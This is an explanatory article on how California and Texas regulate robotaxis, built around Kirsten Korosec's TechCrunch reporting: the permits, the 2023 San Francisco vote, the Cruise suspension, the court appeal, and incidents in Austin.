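# Kirsten Korosec on state and federal regulation of robotaxi deployment

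## Korosec's reporting and the permits California requires

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers on request without a human driver. No single authority in the United States licenses robotaxis. Federal rules cover the vehicle's design, states decide whether it may operate on their roads and take fares, and many cities have little formal say. Kirsten Korosec reports on this system as transportation editor at TechCrunch, an American technology news site. According to her staff biography, she has covered the future of transportation for more than a decade and previously wrote for Fortune, The Verge, Bloomberg, MIT Technology Review and CBS Interactive. She also co-founded and co-hosts The Autonocast, a podcast about automated driving.

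Much of Korosec's writing on regulation appears in the newsletter *TechCrunch Mobility*. In the May 2026 issues, she worked partly from public filings and partly from unnamed sources (Korosec, 2026). The May 8 issue opens with the registration statement that the scooter company Lime had filed that morning for its stock market listing. Under the standing heading "A little bird," she also gives a figure for Uber's investment in a self-driving startup, attributed to one source familiar with the deal. Readers can check the Lime item against the filing, but they have to trust her judgment on the Uber figure. Her unnamed sources for the May 1 issue, on California's new rules for autonomous vehicles (AVs), worked at AV companies, so their complaints about the rules may reflect their employers' interests. The newsletter also rounds up articles by her colleagues Sean O'Kane and Rebecca Bellan, so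 not every story in it is hers.

### Who decides what

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal regulator. It writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which govern design and equipment and are often written for vehicles with a human driver. It can exempt limited numbers of vehicles from those standards, and it oversees recalls. Korosec's May 15 issue describes a typical case, in which Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, updated the software on nearly 4,000 vehicles to help them avoid flooded roads, as part of a recall NHTSA announced. She added that Waymo had not fully solved the problem. Such a recall changes the car but does not determine which streets it may use or whether anyone may pay to ride in it.

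Those are state questions, and California splits them between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an AV may operate on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates limousines and ride-hailing, decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a letter approving a Waymo expansion, explains that because the DMV handles road safety, the CPUC limits its review to whether the DMV's permits are in place and to matters specific to passengers.

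The same letter shows where cities stand. In January 2026 Waymo asked the CPUC to approve service in more of Northern and Southern California. San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System, which runs buses and trolleys and regulates taxicabs, protested. It feared that stopped Waymo cars would block trolley tracks, citing a San Francisco power outage the month before, and that the service would harm the taxi trade. It also argued that cities and counties should have a say in whether driverless service comes to them. Waymo answered that the commission had refused to give municipalities a veto in 2020 because it would produce a patchwork of local rules.

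CPUC staff ruled that none of this was a proper ground for protest. They wrote that road safety was the DMV's responsibility and that local control was a matter for the commission's general rulemaking. They approved the expansion on August 14, 2026. Staff had no power to weigh the transit agency's point about the trolley tracks, so they did not find it wrong. Murga (2026) reported in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that San Diego transportation officials again called for more local authority in November, after a ban on Waymo cars on California freeways and an incident at a trolley station.

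Local officials have one direct power over the cars. Under rules the DMV adopted in April 2026, local emergency officials may temporarily declare an area off limits during an incident. Companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes of the officials' message, and the DMV may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars do not comply.

### The permits in order

A company starts with the DMV, which requires it to test first with a safety driver, who can take over, and then with nobody at the wheel. After both phases, it may apply for a deployment permit, which covers use by the public. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must log 50,000 miles in each testing phase for a light vehicle and provide a "safety case," a structured argument that the hardware,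 the software and the company's operations are safe. The application must also state the operational design domain, the places and conditions in which the vehicle can drive itself. The DMV issues the permit if it is satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. A company that later wants a larger territory must amend its application and wait for approval.

To sell rides, the company also needs an ordinary charter-party carrier permit from the CPUC, the kind limousine operators hold, and one of the four AV permits described in the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

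| Permit | What the company may do | May it charge passengers? |
|---|---|---|
| DMV testing, safety driver | Run trials on public roads with a person ready to take over | No |
| DMV driverless testing | Run trials with nobody at the wheel | No |
| DMV deployment | Put the vehicle into public use | Only with a CPUC deployment permit |
| CPUC Drivered Pilot | Carry passengers in test vehicles with a safety driver | No |
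| CPUC Driverless Pilot | Carry passengers in test vehicles with no driver, over a constant link to remote staff | No |
| CPUC Drivered Deployment | Carry passengers with a safety driver | Yes |
| CPUC Driverless Deployment | Carry passengers with no driver | Yes |

Each pilot permit requires the matching DMV testing permit, and both deployment permits require the DMV's deployment permit. The commission created the pilots in May 2018. For the next two and a half years, companies could give free rides in California but could not charge for them. On November 19, 2020, commissioners approved the two deployment programs, which allowed fares and shared rides (CPUC, 2020). Participating companies must file quarterly data on where trips begin and end, wheelchair-accessible rides, service to disadvantaged communities and miles traveled. Companies operating without a driver must also submit a Passenger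 Safety Plan that explains, among other things, how riders find the right car, reach a human during the trip and get help if someone hostile approaches.

A company first applying for driverless deployment files a "Tier 3 advice letter," which requires a decision by the commission itself. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, objected in 2020 that this process worked against the state's goals for transportation, safety and emissions, according to All Global News' *Robotaxi companies get the green light to charge for rides in California*.

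Waymo applied to charge for driverless rides in December 2022 and won approval on August 10, 2023. The same contested vote let Cruise charge for driverless rides, a few months before the state suspended Cruise. Later changes to the safety plan need only staff approval, which took about six weeks for Waymo in 2024 and eight in 2025. Approval of its 2026 expansion took six and a half months, partly because staff asked about unaccompanied minors and what happens to riders when the whole service breaks down. That approval came nearly nine months after the DMV approved the same expansion.

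The four-permit scheme may change. In September 2026, a commissioner issued a proposed decision, the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), in the rulemaking on AV passenger service.

### Nuro's Lucid robotaxi

Nuro, a Silicon Valley startup, has some but not all of these permits. It supplies the self-driving system for a robotaxi service that Uber plans to run with Lucid's Gravity SUVs. Nuro had held a driverless testing permit for six years, but only for a slow delivery vehicle that it has since abandoned. The DMV confirmed in TechCrunch's *Nuro receives driverless testing permit ahead of Uber robotaxi service launch*, published on May 5, 2026, that it had extended the permit to the Gravity. Electrek reported that the extension covers Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, day or night, at up to 45 miles an hour.

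Three days later Nuro announced that it had also received a permit from the CPUC. In that evening's newsletter, Korosec called them "two critical permits" but didn't say which of the CPUC's four permits Nuro had received. It was the Drivered Pilot permit, the lowest of the four. Together, the two permits let Nuro run an empty Gravity without a driver or carry passengers with a safety driver. Nuro said clearly in its announcement that it could not carry passengers without a safety driver or charge for rides.

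Korosec focused on the money. Citing one unnamed source, she reported that Uber's total commitment to Nuro is nearly $500 million, some of it payable only when Nuro reaches certain milestones. She then linked the permits to those payments: "My educated guess is that Nuro just unlocked one of those milestones." The guess is reasonable, since permits are natural milestones and the timing fits, but her source is not on record as confirming it, and Nuro's announcement mentions no such payment.

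At the time, Lucid expected commercial service in late 2026, though TechCrunch warned that it might not be driverless at first. Kothari reports in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that the three companies announced the start of driverless testing in the Bay Area on November 24, 2026, and now plan to offer paid public rides in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal (2026) reports in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* that the tests cover Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, and that Uber employees are due to ride next.

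That schedule looks tight. To sell rides without a driver, Nuro needs a DMV deployment permit and then the CPUC's Driverless Deployment permit. If the DMV holds it to the new requirement of 50,000 driverless miles (some provisions of the rules phase in later), its cars would together have to drive nearly 400 miles a day from the announcement to the end of March before it could apply. A small fleet can do that, but the agencies would then have no time to review the applications, and Waymo's first one spent eight months at the CPUC alone. If Nuro launched with safety drivers, it would avoid the longer CPUC procedure but still need the DMV deployment permit.

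### Tesla's charter permit

Tesla also sells rides in the Bay Area and calls the service Robotaxi, but it has not advanced through these permits. In March 2025 the CPUC gave it a charter-party carrier permit. BusinessGhana's *What Tesla can and can't do in California* explains that the holder of such a permit owns the cars and employs the drivers, whereas Uber and Lyft hold a different permit, for apps that match passengers with people driving their own cars. The Los Angeles Times (2025) pointed out that the charter permit alone does not authorize AV rides, even with someone behind the wheel. It is a prerequisite for the permits that do.

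Tesla can nevertheless let its software steer, because California counts a vehicle as autonomous only from Level 3 on the engineering body SAE's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving under set conditions. Tesla's system is Level 2, which means that it steers and brakes, but a human must supervise throughout and remains the driver. The ride is therefore legally a limousine trip. In a podcast interview that Electrek (2026) reported in March, a CPUC official named Tsen said, "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service."

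Accounts differ on whether Tesla holds a DMV permit. Tsen's understanding was that it did not, but CBT News had reported in 2025 that Tesla held the DMV's most basic permit, for testing with a safety driver. Tsen hedged and was speaking about another agency's records, so the earlier report may well be right. A testing permit does not allow fares, so the discrepancy does not affect the paid service. EVXL's *Tesla's California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) reported that Tesla had not applied for the CPUC's AV permits as of March 2026 and was not expected to receive any before the end of the year.

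### The DMV's new rules and "Why not both?"

On April 28, 2026, the DMV adopted two new sets of rules, one for testing and one for deployment, totaling about 100 pages. Korosec devoted most of her next issue to them, under the title "How do you issue a ticket to a robotaxi?" She spent several days talking to engineers and policy staff at AV companies. They had strong opinions, but few would voice them publicly, so she also drew on comments the industry had filed on the draft rules.

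Police may now issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" when a driverless car commits a moving violation, and the company must report it to the DMV within 72 hours. Korosec had heard several interpretations of how this would work. Her own was that "it appears there is not a monetary fine attached" and that the notices would instead give the DMV data to help it spot problems and act on them. When industry sources told her that such data matters more than a fine, she asked in print, "Why not both?"

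The California DMV's own summary matches her account in describing the notices and saying that police can "cite" companies, but it mentions neither the 72-hour deadline nor any fine. It also says the DMV may now limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather it drives. This makes the industry's answer stronger than it looks in her newsletter, because a cap on the fleet could cost a business that earns money per car far more than a stack of traffic tickets. But the agency must notice a pattern and decide to act before it imposes a cap, while a fine follows from the violation itself. California could use both, so her question still applies.

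Starting in 2028, a new state law, SB 1246, will allow local penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Moon (2026) gives the same threshold in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. For an illegal left turn, the company still receives only a notice.

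Korosec found the industry both relieved and annoyed by the new data reporting rules. Companies were relieved to stop filing annual disengagement reports, which counted the times a human had to take over from the software. Companies applied different standards, so nobody could use the counts to compare them. They must now report a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure," roughly a malfunction that affects the car's ability to drive. Her sources thought this measure was clearer than the old one, though imperfect. According to the DMV's summary, companies must also report hard braking, vehicles that stop and cannot move, and miles traveled, and file more detailed collision reports.

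People in the industry were annoyed by how much data they have to collect and share, and the word "burdensome" came up in every conversation Korosec had with them. The obligations have grown; *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Covington, describes the new framework as more rigorous and notes that the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis continue unchanged. It is hard to judge how heavy the burden is, because nobody in Korosec's account puts a cost on it. She also includes no police officer, firefighter or city official who might have said how useful the data is to them.

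She was briefer on emergencies, reporting that companies must update their first-responder plans every year, give responders a way to override the vehicle manually, and answer their calls within 30 seconds. Her wording closely follows the DMV's press release, so it doesn't independently confirm what the regulation says. She omitted the two-minute evacuation order, arguably the rule a fire chief would care about most.

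The DMV dropped its ban on autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, which was good news for trucking companies. Daniel Goff of the trucking company Kodiak, one of the few people to speak to Korosec on the record, told her that Kodiak was already preparing its application. Heavy vehicles must cover 500,000 miles at each testing phase, ten times the requirement for cars. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Kodiak and its competitor Aurora received the first testing permits in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

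Korosec also polled her readers on the rules and published the results a week later. About 41% thought the rules "hit the mark," 27.6% thought they went too far and 31% thought they were not restrictive enough. The respondents were self-selected readers of a transportation newsletter, and she did not say how many there were, so the figures are weak evidence of opinion in California or even in the industry. She also asked for a single verdict on trucks, data reporting and traffic violations, so a reader who welcomed the trucks and wanted fines for the robotaxis had no suitable option.

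## The 2023 San Francisco vote, the city's objections and the suspension of Cruise

On August 10, 2023, the CPUC voted 3-1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Both companies already ran cars without drivers throughout the city, but they could not charge for most of those rides. The CPUC's press release (2023) lists what each company was allowed to do before the vote.

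| Service in San Francisco | Cruise before the vote | Waymo before the vote | Both after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid rides with a safety driver | Whole city, any hour | Whole city, any hour | Whole city, any hour |
| Free driverless rides | Whole city, any hour | Whole city, any hour | Whole city, any hour |
| Paid driverless rides | Limited areas, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | None | Whole city, any hour |

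Only the last row changed. This mattered because a company loses money on every free ride, so the bar on fares had given both companies a reason to keep their fleets small. The commission did not replace the bar with a cap. The CPUC's *Resolution Approving Waymo LLC’s Application* (2023) sets no limit on hours, territory or fleet size beyond the terms of Waymo's DMV permit, which covered the whole city and part of San Mateo County, at up to 65 miles an hour, in rain and fog. Each company had several hundred cars at the time. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had recently spoken of thousands on an earnings call, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Massive expansion of driverless robotaxis approved for San Francisco*.

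### What the city wanted

San Francisco's Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), the county transportation authority and the mayor's disability office protested Waymo's application to run a paid driverless service. They did not oppose such service in principle, but objected that Waymo wanted blanket approval for more than 95% of the city's road miles, including at rush hour, which would leave every later decision about growth to the company. They asked the commission to keep the paid service out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, let the fleet grow in fixed steps, and publish new performance data for at least 30 days before each expansion.

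Much of the city's evidence came from the fire department. By the time of the vote, the department had reported 55 cases of robotaxis getting in its way, most in the preceding few months. In a motion filed six days after the vote, San Francisco (2023) put the number at nearly 60 since April 2022, among more than 600 reports from residents and city employees of driverless cars disrupting city streets. On April 25, 2023, a Waymo car on a narrow street did not yield to a fire truck on an emergency call, and the truck had to back up and take another route. Twice, a Waymo car stopped within 15 feet of a fire station driveway and kept the vehicles inside from leaving. On August 5, a Waymo car drove into a firefighting scene at the Legion of Honor museum and stopped between the engine and a burning vehicle, so firefighters had to interrupt their work to move the Waymo.

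These examples fixed a weakness in the city's original protest, in which the agencies had conceded that most of the recorded incidents did not involve Waymo. The agencies could not tell whether Waymo drove better or just drove less, because only redacted versions of the company's operating data were public.

The California Transit Association also objected, citing driverless cars that had blocked buses and light rail vehicles and held up hundreds of riders. Los Angeles's transportation department wanted cities to have permitting authority over how many robotaxis operated and where. The objections led to a delay of about two months, and on August 7 the commission held a conference on emergency response. Waymo testified there that it had taken ten minutes on average to resolve each of 58 incidents in which a car had to be retrieved. The city pointed out in its motion that a fire can double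 in size in one minute.

### How the commission and Waymo answered

Commission staff ruled that the city's arguments were not grounds for a protest, because a protest may not reopen something the commission has already decided or rest purely on policy. The commission answered the arguments anyway. Its 2020 decision on deployment set out no stages for a company to pass through, and it left the DMV to judge whether the cars could drive safely. The commission therefore declined to shrink the territory the DMV had approved or cap the fleet. It also refused to delegate any of its authority over passenger carriers to cities, which could enforce the Vehicle Code and their own ordinances.

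Waymo had similarly argued that it had met every existing requirement and that new facts, such as unplanned stops, did not belong in an advice-letter proceeding. It too told the cities to use ordinary traffic enforcement. That remedy was limited because police had no driver to cite for a moving violation when nobody was at the wheel, and the DMV did not create a notice for such cases until 2026.

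The two sides also disagreed about Waymo's safety record. The commission had written that Waymo's driverless cars had been in no injury collisions in California. San Francisco answered that federal data showed at least four injury collisions involving Waymo's cars, and that the company's injury rate appeared to be higher than the average human driver's. All four collisions happened with a test driver in the car, so they did not contradict the commission's statement, which covered only driverless cars.

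The city's comparison with human drivers did not hold up. As far as the commission could tell, the city had scaled up two collisions in an estimated 1.9 million miles to a rate per 100 million miles, then compared it with a national average that includes both city streets and country roads. The scaled rate is about 105 collisions per 100 million miles, but with only two collisions, the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 13 to 380. Waymo said its car touched nothing in one of the cases. In the other, a car hit the Waymo vehicle from behind while it was waiting at a red arrow, then drove off.

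The commission was right to reject the figure, but it should have been cautious about calling Waymo's record "good," since that judgment also rested on very few miles. Commissioner John Reynolds, who voted for the permits, acknowledged that the data needed to compare AVs with human drivers did not yet exist.

The commission's reasoning about the fire department's reports was weaker. It agreed that unplanned stops and bad encounters with first responders were hazards, but wrote that "these anecdotes" were not robust enough to change its conclusions. The city had little to offer except anecdotes because no state or federal rule required the companies to report such incidents. The commission had begun drafting new reporting requirements in May, but it approved the permits before those requirements could produce any data.

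Genevieve Shiroma, the only commissioner to vote no, wanted the companies to explain before the vote why their cars kept interfering with emergency crews and what they would do about it. She did not oppose robotaxis themselves. John Reynolds, who had been Cruise's top lawyer before he joined the commission, replied that the DMV was responsible for safety and that the commission could not change its 2020 rules without a lengthy rulemaking. Darcie Houck and the commission's president, Alice Reynolds, voted with him, and the fifth commissioner was absent.

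### From the vote to the fleet cut

Three days after the vote, Korosec (2023), in *Cruise and Waymo score a win and a surprising deal*, called it a win for the industry but added that "the war to win over the public is hardly over." The piece appeared in The Station, TechCrunch's transportation newsletter at the time. Its opening is unsigned but very probably Korosec's, since the contact line gives Korosec's address and Rebecca Bellan signed only the section on scooters and bikes.

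She had some evidence for this, since the commission had heard hundreds of public comments that she described as "pretty evenly split." The written responses were much more favorable. Waymo's application drew 38 letters of support, including from chambers of commerce, disability groups and Mothers Against Drunk Driving, compared with one protest and two letters of concern. Organizations with the staff to write to a utilities commission were mostly in favor. The people who came to speak were more divided, even within the disability community. Several blind speakers supported the expansion, while several wheelchair users opposed it because the cars could not accommodate them.

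Mission Local's *Cruise autonomous vehicles malfunction and clog up North Beach* reports that around ten Cruise cars malfunctioned and blocked streets in North Beach the day after the vote. On August 16 the city asked the commission to put both approvals on hold until it could consider a request for rehearing. In deciding whether to grant such a stay, the commission weighs the harm to the party asking, its chances of winning, the balance of harms and other relevant factors. San Francisco argued that a stay would do Waymo little harm, since its driverless cars could remain on the road and only the paid service would be postponed, while a larger fleet would block more fire engines. On the merits, the city claimed that the commission had admitted the hazards but imposed no conditions to reduce them, and that adding thousands of cars required an environmental review under state law. The commission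 had already addressed the environmental argument in the resolution, saying that the effects were too speculative to study and that the new service would generate the data for any review.

The next night a Cruise car entered the intersection of Polk and Turk streets on a green light and collided with a fire truck that appeared to be on its way to an emergency. The Cruise car's passenger was hurt. Cruise said the car had recognized the risk and braked but could not avoid the crash, KQED reported. The company added that its cars had encountered emergency vehicles more than 168,000 times in the first seven months of the year, though that figure does not show how many of the encounters went badly.

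Korosec covered the DMV's response on August 18, in TechCrunch's *Cruise told by regulators to ‘immediately’ reduce robotaxi fleet 50% following crash* (2023). The agency was investigating "recent concerning incidents" and asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the meantime, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. Her article is a news report with little commentary, but she connected the crash to the previous week's stalled cars and to the city's motions. She wrote that Cruise's run of mishaps threatened to derail its commercial plans, and ten weeks later the company had no driverless service.

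Cruise agreed to the cut, according to Reuters' *California regulator probes crashes involving GM's Cruise robotaxis* (2023). The DMV had phrased it as a request, but reminded Cruise in the same statement that it could suspend or revoke the company's permits. Within eight days of the CPUC's refusal to cap either company's fleet, Cruise had a cap. This is consistent with the commission's position that such limits were the DMV's business. It also shows that the city's idea of restricting fleet size was workable, but that San Francisco had taken it to an agency that would not use it.

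### The October collision and the end of Cruise

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an unidentified vehicle hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk near Fifth and Market streets. The pedestrian fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard, ran the person over and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, driving about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour before it stopped again.

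The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives this account and also describes a meeting the next day. Cruise's representatives showed DMV and highway patrol officials a video that ended at the first stop, and did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on October 13. Cruise maintained that it had shared the video proactively, according to *Cruise Control*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The DMV's version is more detailed and dates both the meeting and the delivery of the footage, but it comes from the agency that brought the charge.

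On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four provisions of its regulations. The DMV applied two to the deployment permit, on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The other two cover conduct that makes testing an unreasonable risk to the public and practices that require an immediate suspension. In its order, the DMV treated the missing footage as a safety problem in itself, because the omission had kept the agency from evaluating the cars properly and in time.

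The suspension took effect at once and had no end date. Cruise could ask for a hearing, which the DMV would have to hold within 21 days, but its cars would stay off the road in the meantime, except for testing with a safety driver. *State Pulls Self-Driving Cruise Taxis From Road After Terrifying Oct. 2 Incident* (Sumagaysay, 2023) reported that two state agencies suspended Cruise that day. The CPUC did not have to make a separate judgment, because under its 2020 decision a company that loses its DMV permit automatically loses its place in the commission's deployment program.

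In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, said that the DMV's action "vindicates the significant public safety concerns raised by San Francisco" and urged the CPUC to reconsider its August decision. He was only partly right, because none of the DMV's grounds concerned blocked streets or fire engines, which had been the main part of the city's case. A stay would also probably not have kept the Cruise car away from Fifth and Market that night. Before the August vote, Cruise could already run free driverless rides across the whole city at any hour, and the city had asked only to return to those terms.

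The suspension fits the commission's argument better, since the DMV, which is responsible for road safety, acted forcefully. But the DMV came close to missing the most important part of the collision. The CPUC relied on the DMV to judge whether the cars were safe, and the DMV relied on Cruise to show it what had happened. The DMV learned the rest through luck, or at least through another agency's diligence. The episode does support the city's request, made from the start, for better incident data.

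Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* that Cruise soon stopped all its driverless cars across the country, saying it wanted to "earn public trust." Vogt resigned. By early December, Fortune (2023) reported, Cruise had lost nearly $6 billion since the end of 2019 on a service that General Motors had expected to bring in $1 billion of revenue by 2025. General Motors' chief executive, Mary Barra, said then that the company was working on "righting the ship." In December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work and use the technology for driver assistance in its own cars, citing the time and money needed to build up the business and the growing competition.

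### The city's appeal against Waymo's permit

Waymo had received the same permission on the same day and continued to use it. San Francisco had applied for a rehearing on September 11, but the commission had not acted on that application or the request for a stay when the DMV suspended Cruise six weeks later. In December 2023 the city went to the state Court of Appeal. It wanted Waymo's permit revoked and the commission to write reporting requirements and safety benchmarks, according to The Robot Report.

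The court ruled for the commission on January 14, 2025, in *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission*. Perkins Coie's summary, *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, shows that the outcome depended heavily on the standard of review. California's constitution created the CPUC, and the court gave its findings a "strong presumption" of correctness. It would overturn the decision only if no reasonable person could have reached it, so the city could not win just by showing that the permit was unwise.

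San Francisco's main argument was that the commission had looked after passengers and neglected everyone else on the street. The court found it reasonable for the commission to focus on passengers and leave the cars' operational safety to the DMV, which had a legal duty to assess it, had done so, and knew far more about the subject. The commission had also chosen this focus openly in the 2020 decision, which nobody challenged at the time. For a city, this is the least satisfying part of the outcome, because San Francisco would have had to contest a general framework in 2020, before it had fire department reports to cite, and by 2023 the framework was settled.

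The city also argued that an advice letter was the wrong procedure for such a controversial permit. Advice letters are meant for requests that the commission can judge by its existing rules, and San Francisco thought Waymo's request raised major new policy questions. The court answered that the commission may set its own procedures unless it manifestly abuses that power or misreads its governing law. The 2020 decision called for a Tier 3 advice letter, and Waymo had filed one.

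The court found that incidents involving driverless Waymo cars were few and relatively minor, which was adequate support for calling the safety record "good." Bloomberg Law's *Waymo’s San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court’s Safety Nod* (2025) reported that the justices rejected the city's extrapolated crash rate for the same reasons the commission had given. They accepted that Waymo's cars had broken traffic laws in isolated cases, but the commission denies or revokes a permit only for "repeated or egregious violations," and the court saw neither. The court did not find that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, or that the city's firefighters were wrong about what they saw.

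Seven months later, in *Center for Biological Diversity Inc v Public Utilities Com* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a lower court had been too deferential to the CPUC and should have used its independent judgment. That dispute was about whether a tariff for customer-generated power was consistent with the Public Utilities Code, as Bond Case Briefs' *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Commission* (2025) explains. The Supreme Court disapproved three earlier appeal rulings by name, but not the one in San Francisco's case.

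The robotaxi decision is still more vulnerable to legal challenge than it was. The stated purpose of the law on charter-party carriers is to promote "carrier and public safety." Whether those words require the CPUC to examine road safety itself is a question of statutory interpretation, and a court today might not defer to the commission's answer. The court could still agree with the commission, and the findings about Waymo's record would be much harder to overturn because they are findings of fact.

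Waymo's service area kept growing while the case went on. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024) approved an expansion in March 2024 over protests from local governments. When Waymo asked to extend its service down the Peninsula and into San José a year later, the CPUC (2025) recorded 23 letters of support and no protests. Resistance may have faded as people got used to the cars, and local governments may also have noticed that protests weren't working.

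San Francisco has since turned to the process that the commission recommended in 2023. The county transportation authority endorsed its own permitting scheme, which it has no power to put into effect, in SFCTA's *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025). In January 2026, in the CPUC's new rulemaking on AV passenger service, a judge asked companies and others how stopped AVs had affected police and fire services during the power outages that began on December 20, 2025. SFMTA (2026) replied in February. Shiroma had wanted the companies to answer much the same question before the 2023 vote.

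## State laws that override cities, and places that withhold permission

San Francisco lost its challenge to Waymo's permit, but it could object in a state proceeding. Cities in Texas have no such proceeding because the legislature has barred them from regulating AVs. When a higher level of government stops a lower one from making its own rules, it is called preemption. Whether Congress should preempt state rules is a separate dispute.

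A preemption law usually stops a city from deciding whether and how a service starts through measures such as permits, fees, fleet caps and limits on hours or streets. Police can usually still enforce state traffic law, and fire and ambulance services can usually still plan for the cars. Companies answer to a state agency instead of the city, and states differ widely in what they ask companies to prove. As of April 2026, 26 states allowed full deployment, according to a map in MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands*.

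In her May 1 issue, Korosec explained that her newsletter, which has no regional focus, devotes so much space to California's rules because state policies can have "widespread implications" for technology companies. She has written less about the text of other states' laws. Her items on Texas that spring were mostly about what the cars did after the state allowed them.

### What Texas forbids and what it requires

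Section 545.452(b) of the Texas *Transportation Code* bars cities and counties from imposing "a franchise or other regulation related to the operation" of an AV. A franchise is the formal permission that cities have traditionally given to businesses that use their streets, such as taxi companies. "Other regulation" is much broader, and seems to cover a fleet cap, a curfew or a closed zone around a stadium.

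The ban the legislature passed in 2017 also applied to state agencies, as older wording on the City of Austin's website shows, so for eight years neither cities nor state agencies could write operating rules specifically for driverless cars. A 2025 law, SB 2807, returned that power to the state but not to cities. State agencies may now regulate AVs as long as they do not discriminate against them, and the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (Texas DMV) licenses companies that run them commercially without a human driver. It opened applications in April 2026, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicle Application System* (2026), and has required an authorization since May 28.

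| | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|
| State approval for paid driverless rides | One AV authorization from the Texas DMV | DMV permits, then a CPUC permit |
| Evidence that the cars are safe | The company's written statement | 50,000 test miles in each phase and a safety case |
| Moving violation with nobody at the wheel | Citation to the company | Notice that the company must report to the DMV |
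| Cars that endanger the public | Notice and time to fix the problem before any suspension | DMV may suspend the permit at once |
| Emergency scenes | Plan telling responders how to handle the car | Similar plan, plus a duty to leave a closed area when told |

A company applying for authorization in Texas states that its cars are registered and insured, carry a recording device, comply with federal safety standards, can obey traffic law, and can come to a safe stop if the system fails. If the paperwork is complete, the Texas DMV "shall approve" the application, so no official has to judge whether the cars drive well. According to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the authorization is free and never expires. Operating without authorization is a misdemeanor, and each day counts as a separate offense.

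The department uses its judgment only when something goes wrong, and the procedure is slow. It must find that a car is not in safe condition and that operating it has caused serious injury or is likely to. It then sends the company its evidence and allows a reasonable period for repairs. If the company does not fix the problem in time, the department can decide to suspend the company's authorization, but the company may ask for a review, and the suspension takes effect only when the decision is final. The company can then request a hearing. If the state does not hold one within 60 days of the final decision, the authorization is automatically reinstated.

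In Texas, Cruise would have received a notice and a deadline instead of an immediate suspension, and its cars could have kept driving in the meantime. The Texas DMV can suspend a company immediately only for paperwork failures, such as not updating its documents within 30 days of a material change.

### School buses and ambulances in Austin

Self-driving cars have operated in Austin since the mid-2010s, and the main power Texas has left local police is issuing tickets. Between August 2025 and March 2026, the school district's police ticketed Waymo 25 times for passing stopped school buses, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Waymo paid each ticket on time, but the violations continued. In November the company refused the district's request to pause service while children were being picked up and dropped off. It updated its software that month and issued a recall in December, after federal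 investigators opened a case.

"The Waymos were not learning," the district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, told the Tribune. He said human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that in a later violation, in January, a Waymo car passed a bus because a remote worker had wrongly told it that it could. On April 3, Korosec wrote that the district's attempt to help Waymo solve the problem "didn't work" and pointed readers to a Wired article about it.

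These tickets bear on Korosec's question about data and fines in California. Texas does fine the company, and ordinary traffic fines evidently did not stop violations by a fleet whose behavior depends on software. That supports her industry sources, who thought data mattered more. But the violations continued even though Waymo had the district's data by November, so data without the power to restrict the cars was not enough either.

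A Waymo car drew national attention on March 1, 2026, when it blocked an ambulance after a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in Austin's nightlife district. The car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street about eight minutes after the first emergency call, and the ambulance took another route. A police officer got into the car and drove it into a garage. Waymo told CBS News Texas that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way, according to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*. Emergency officials said the blockage did not affect patient care.

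A few minutes later, four or five Waymo cars stood at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances backing up behind them, which may have been the more serious problem. A fire department battalion chief described the delay at an April 29 city council hearing covered by the Austin Chronicle. Firefighters and police waved the cars forward for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, but the cars moved only after someone reached Waymo's remote staff. The city had expected the company to keep its cars about 1,000 feet from a major emergency, but Waymo closed off a much smaller area. A police lieutenant said officers had noticed since July 2023 that AVs followed traffic signals more reliably than an officer's directions.

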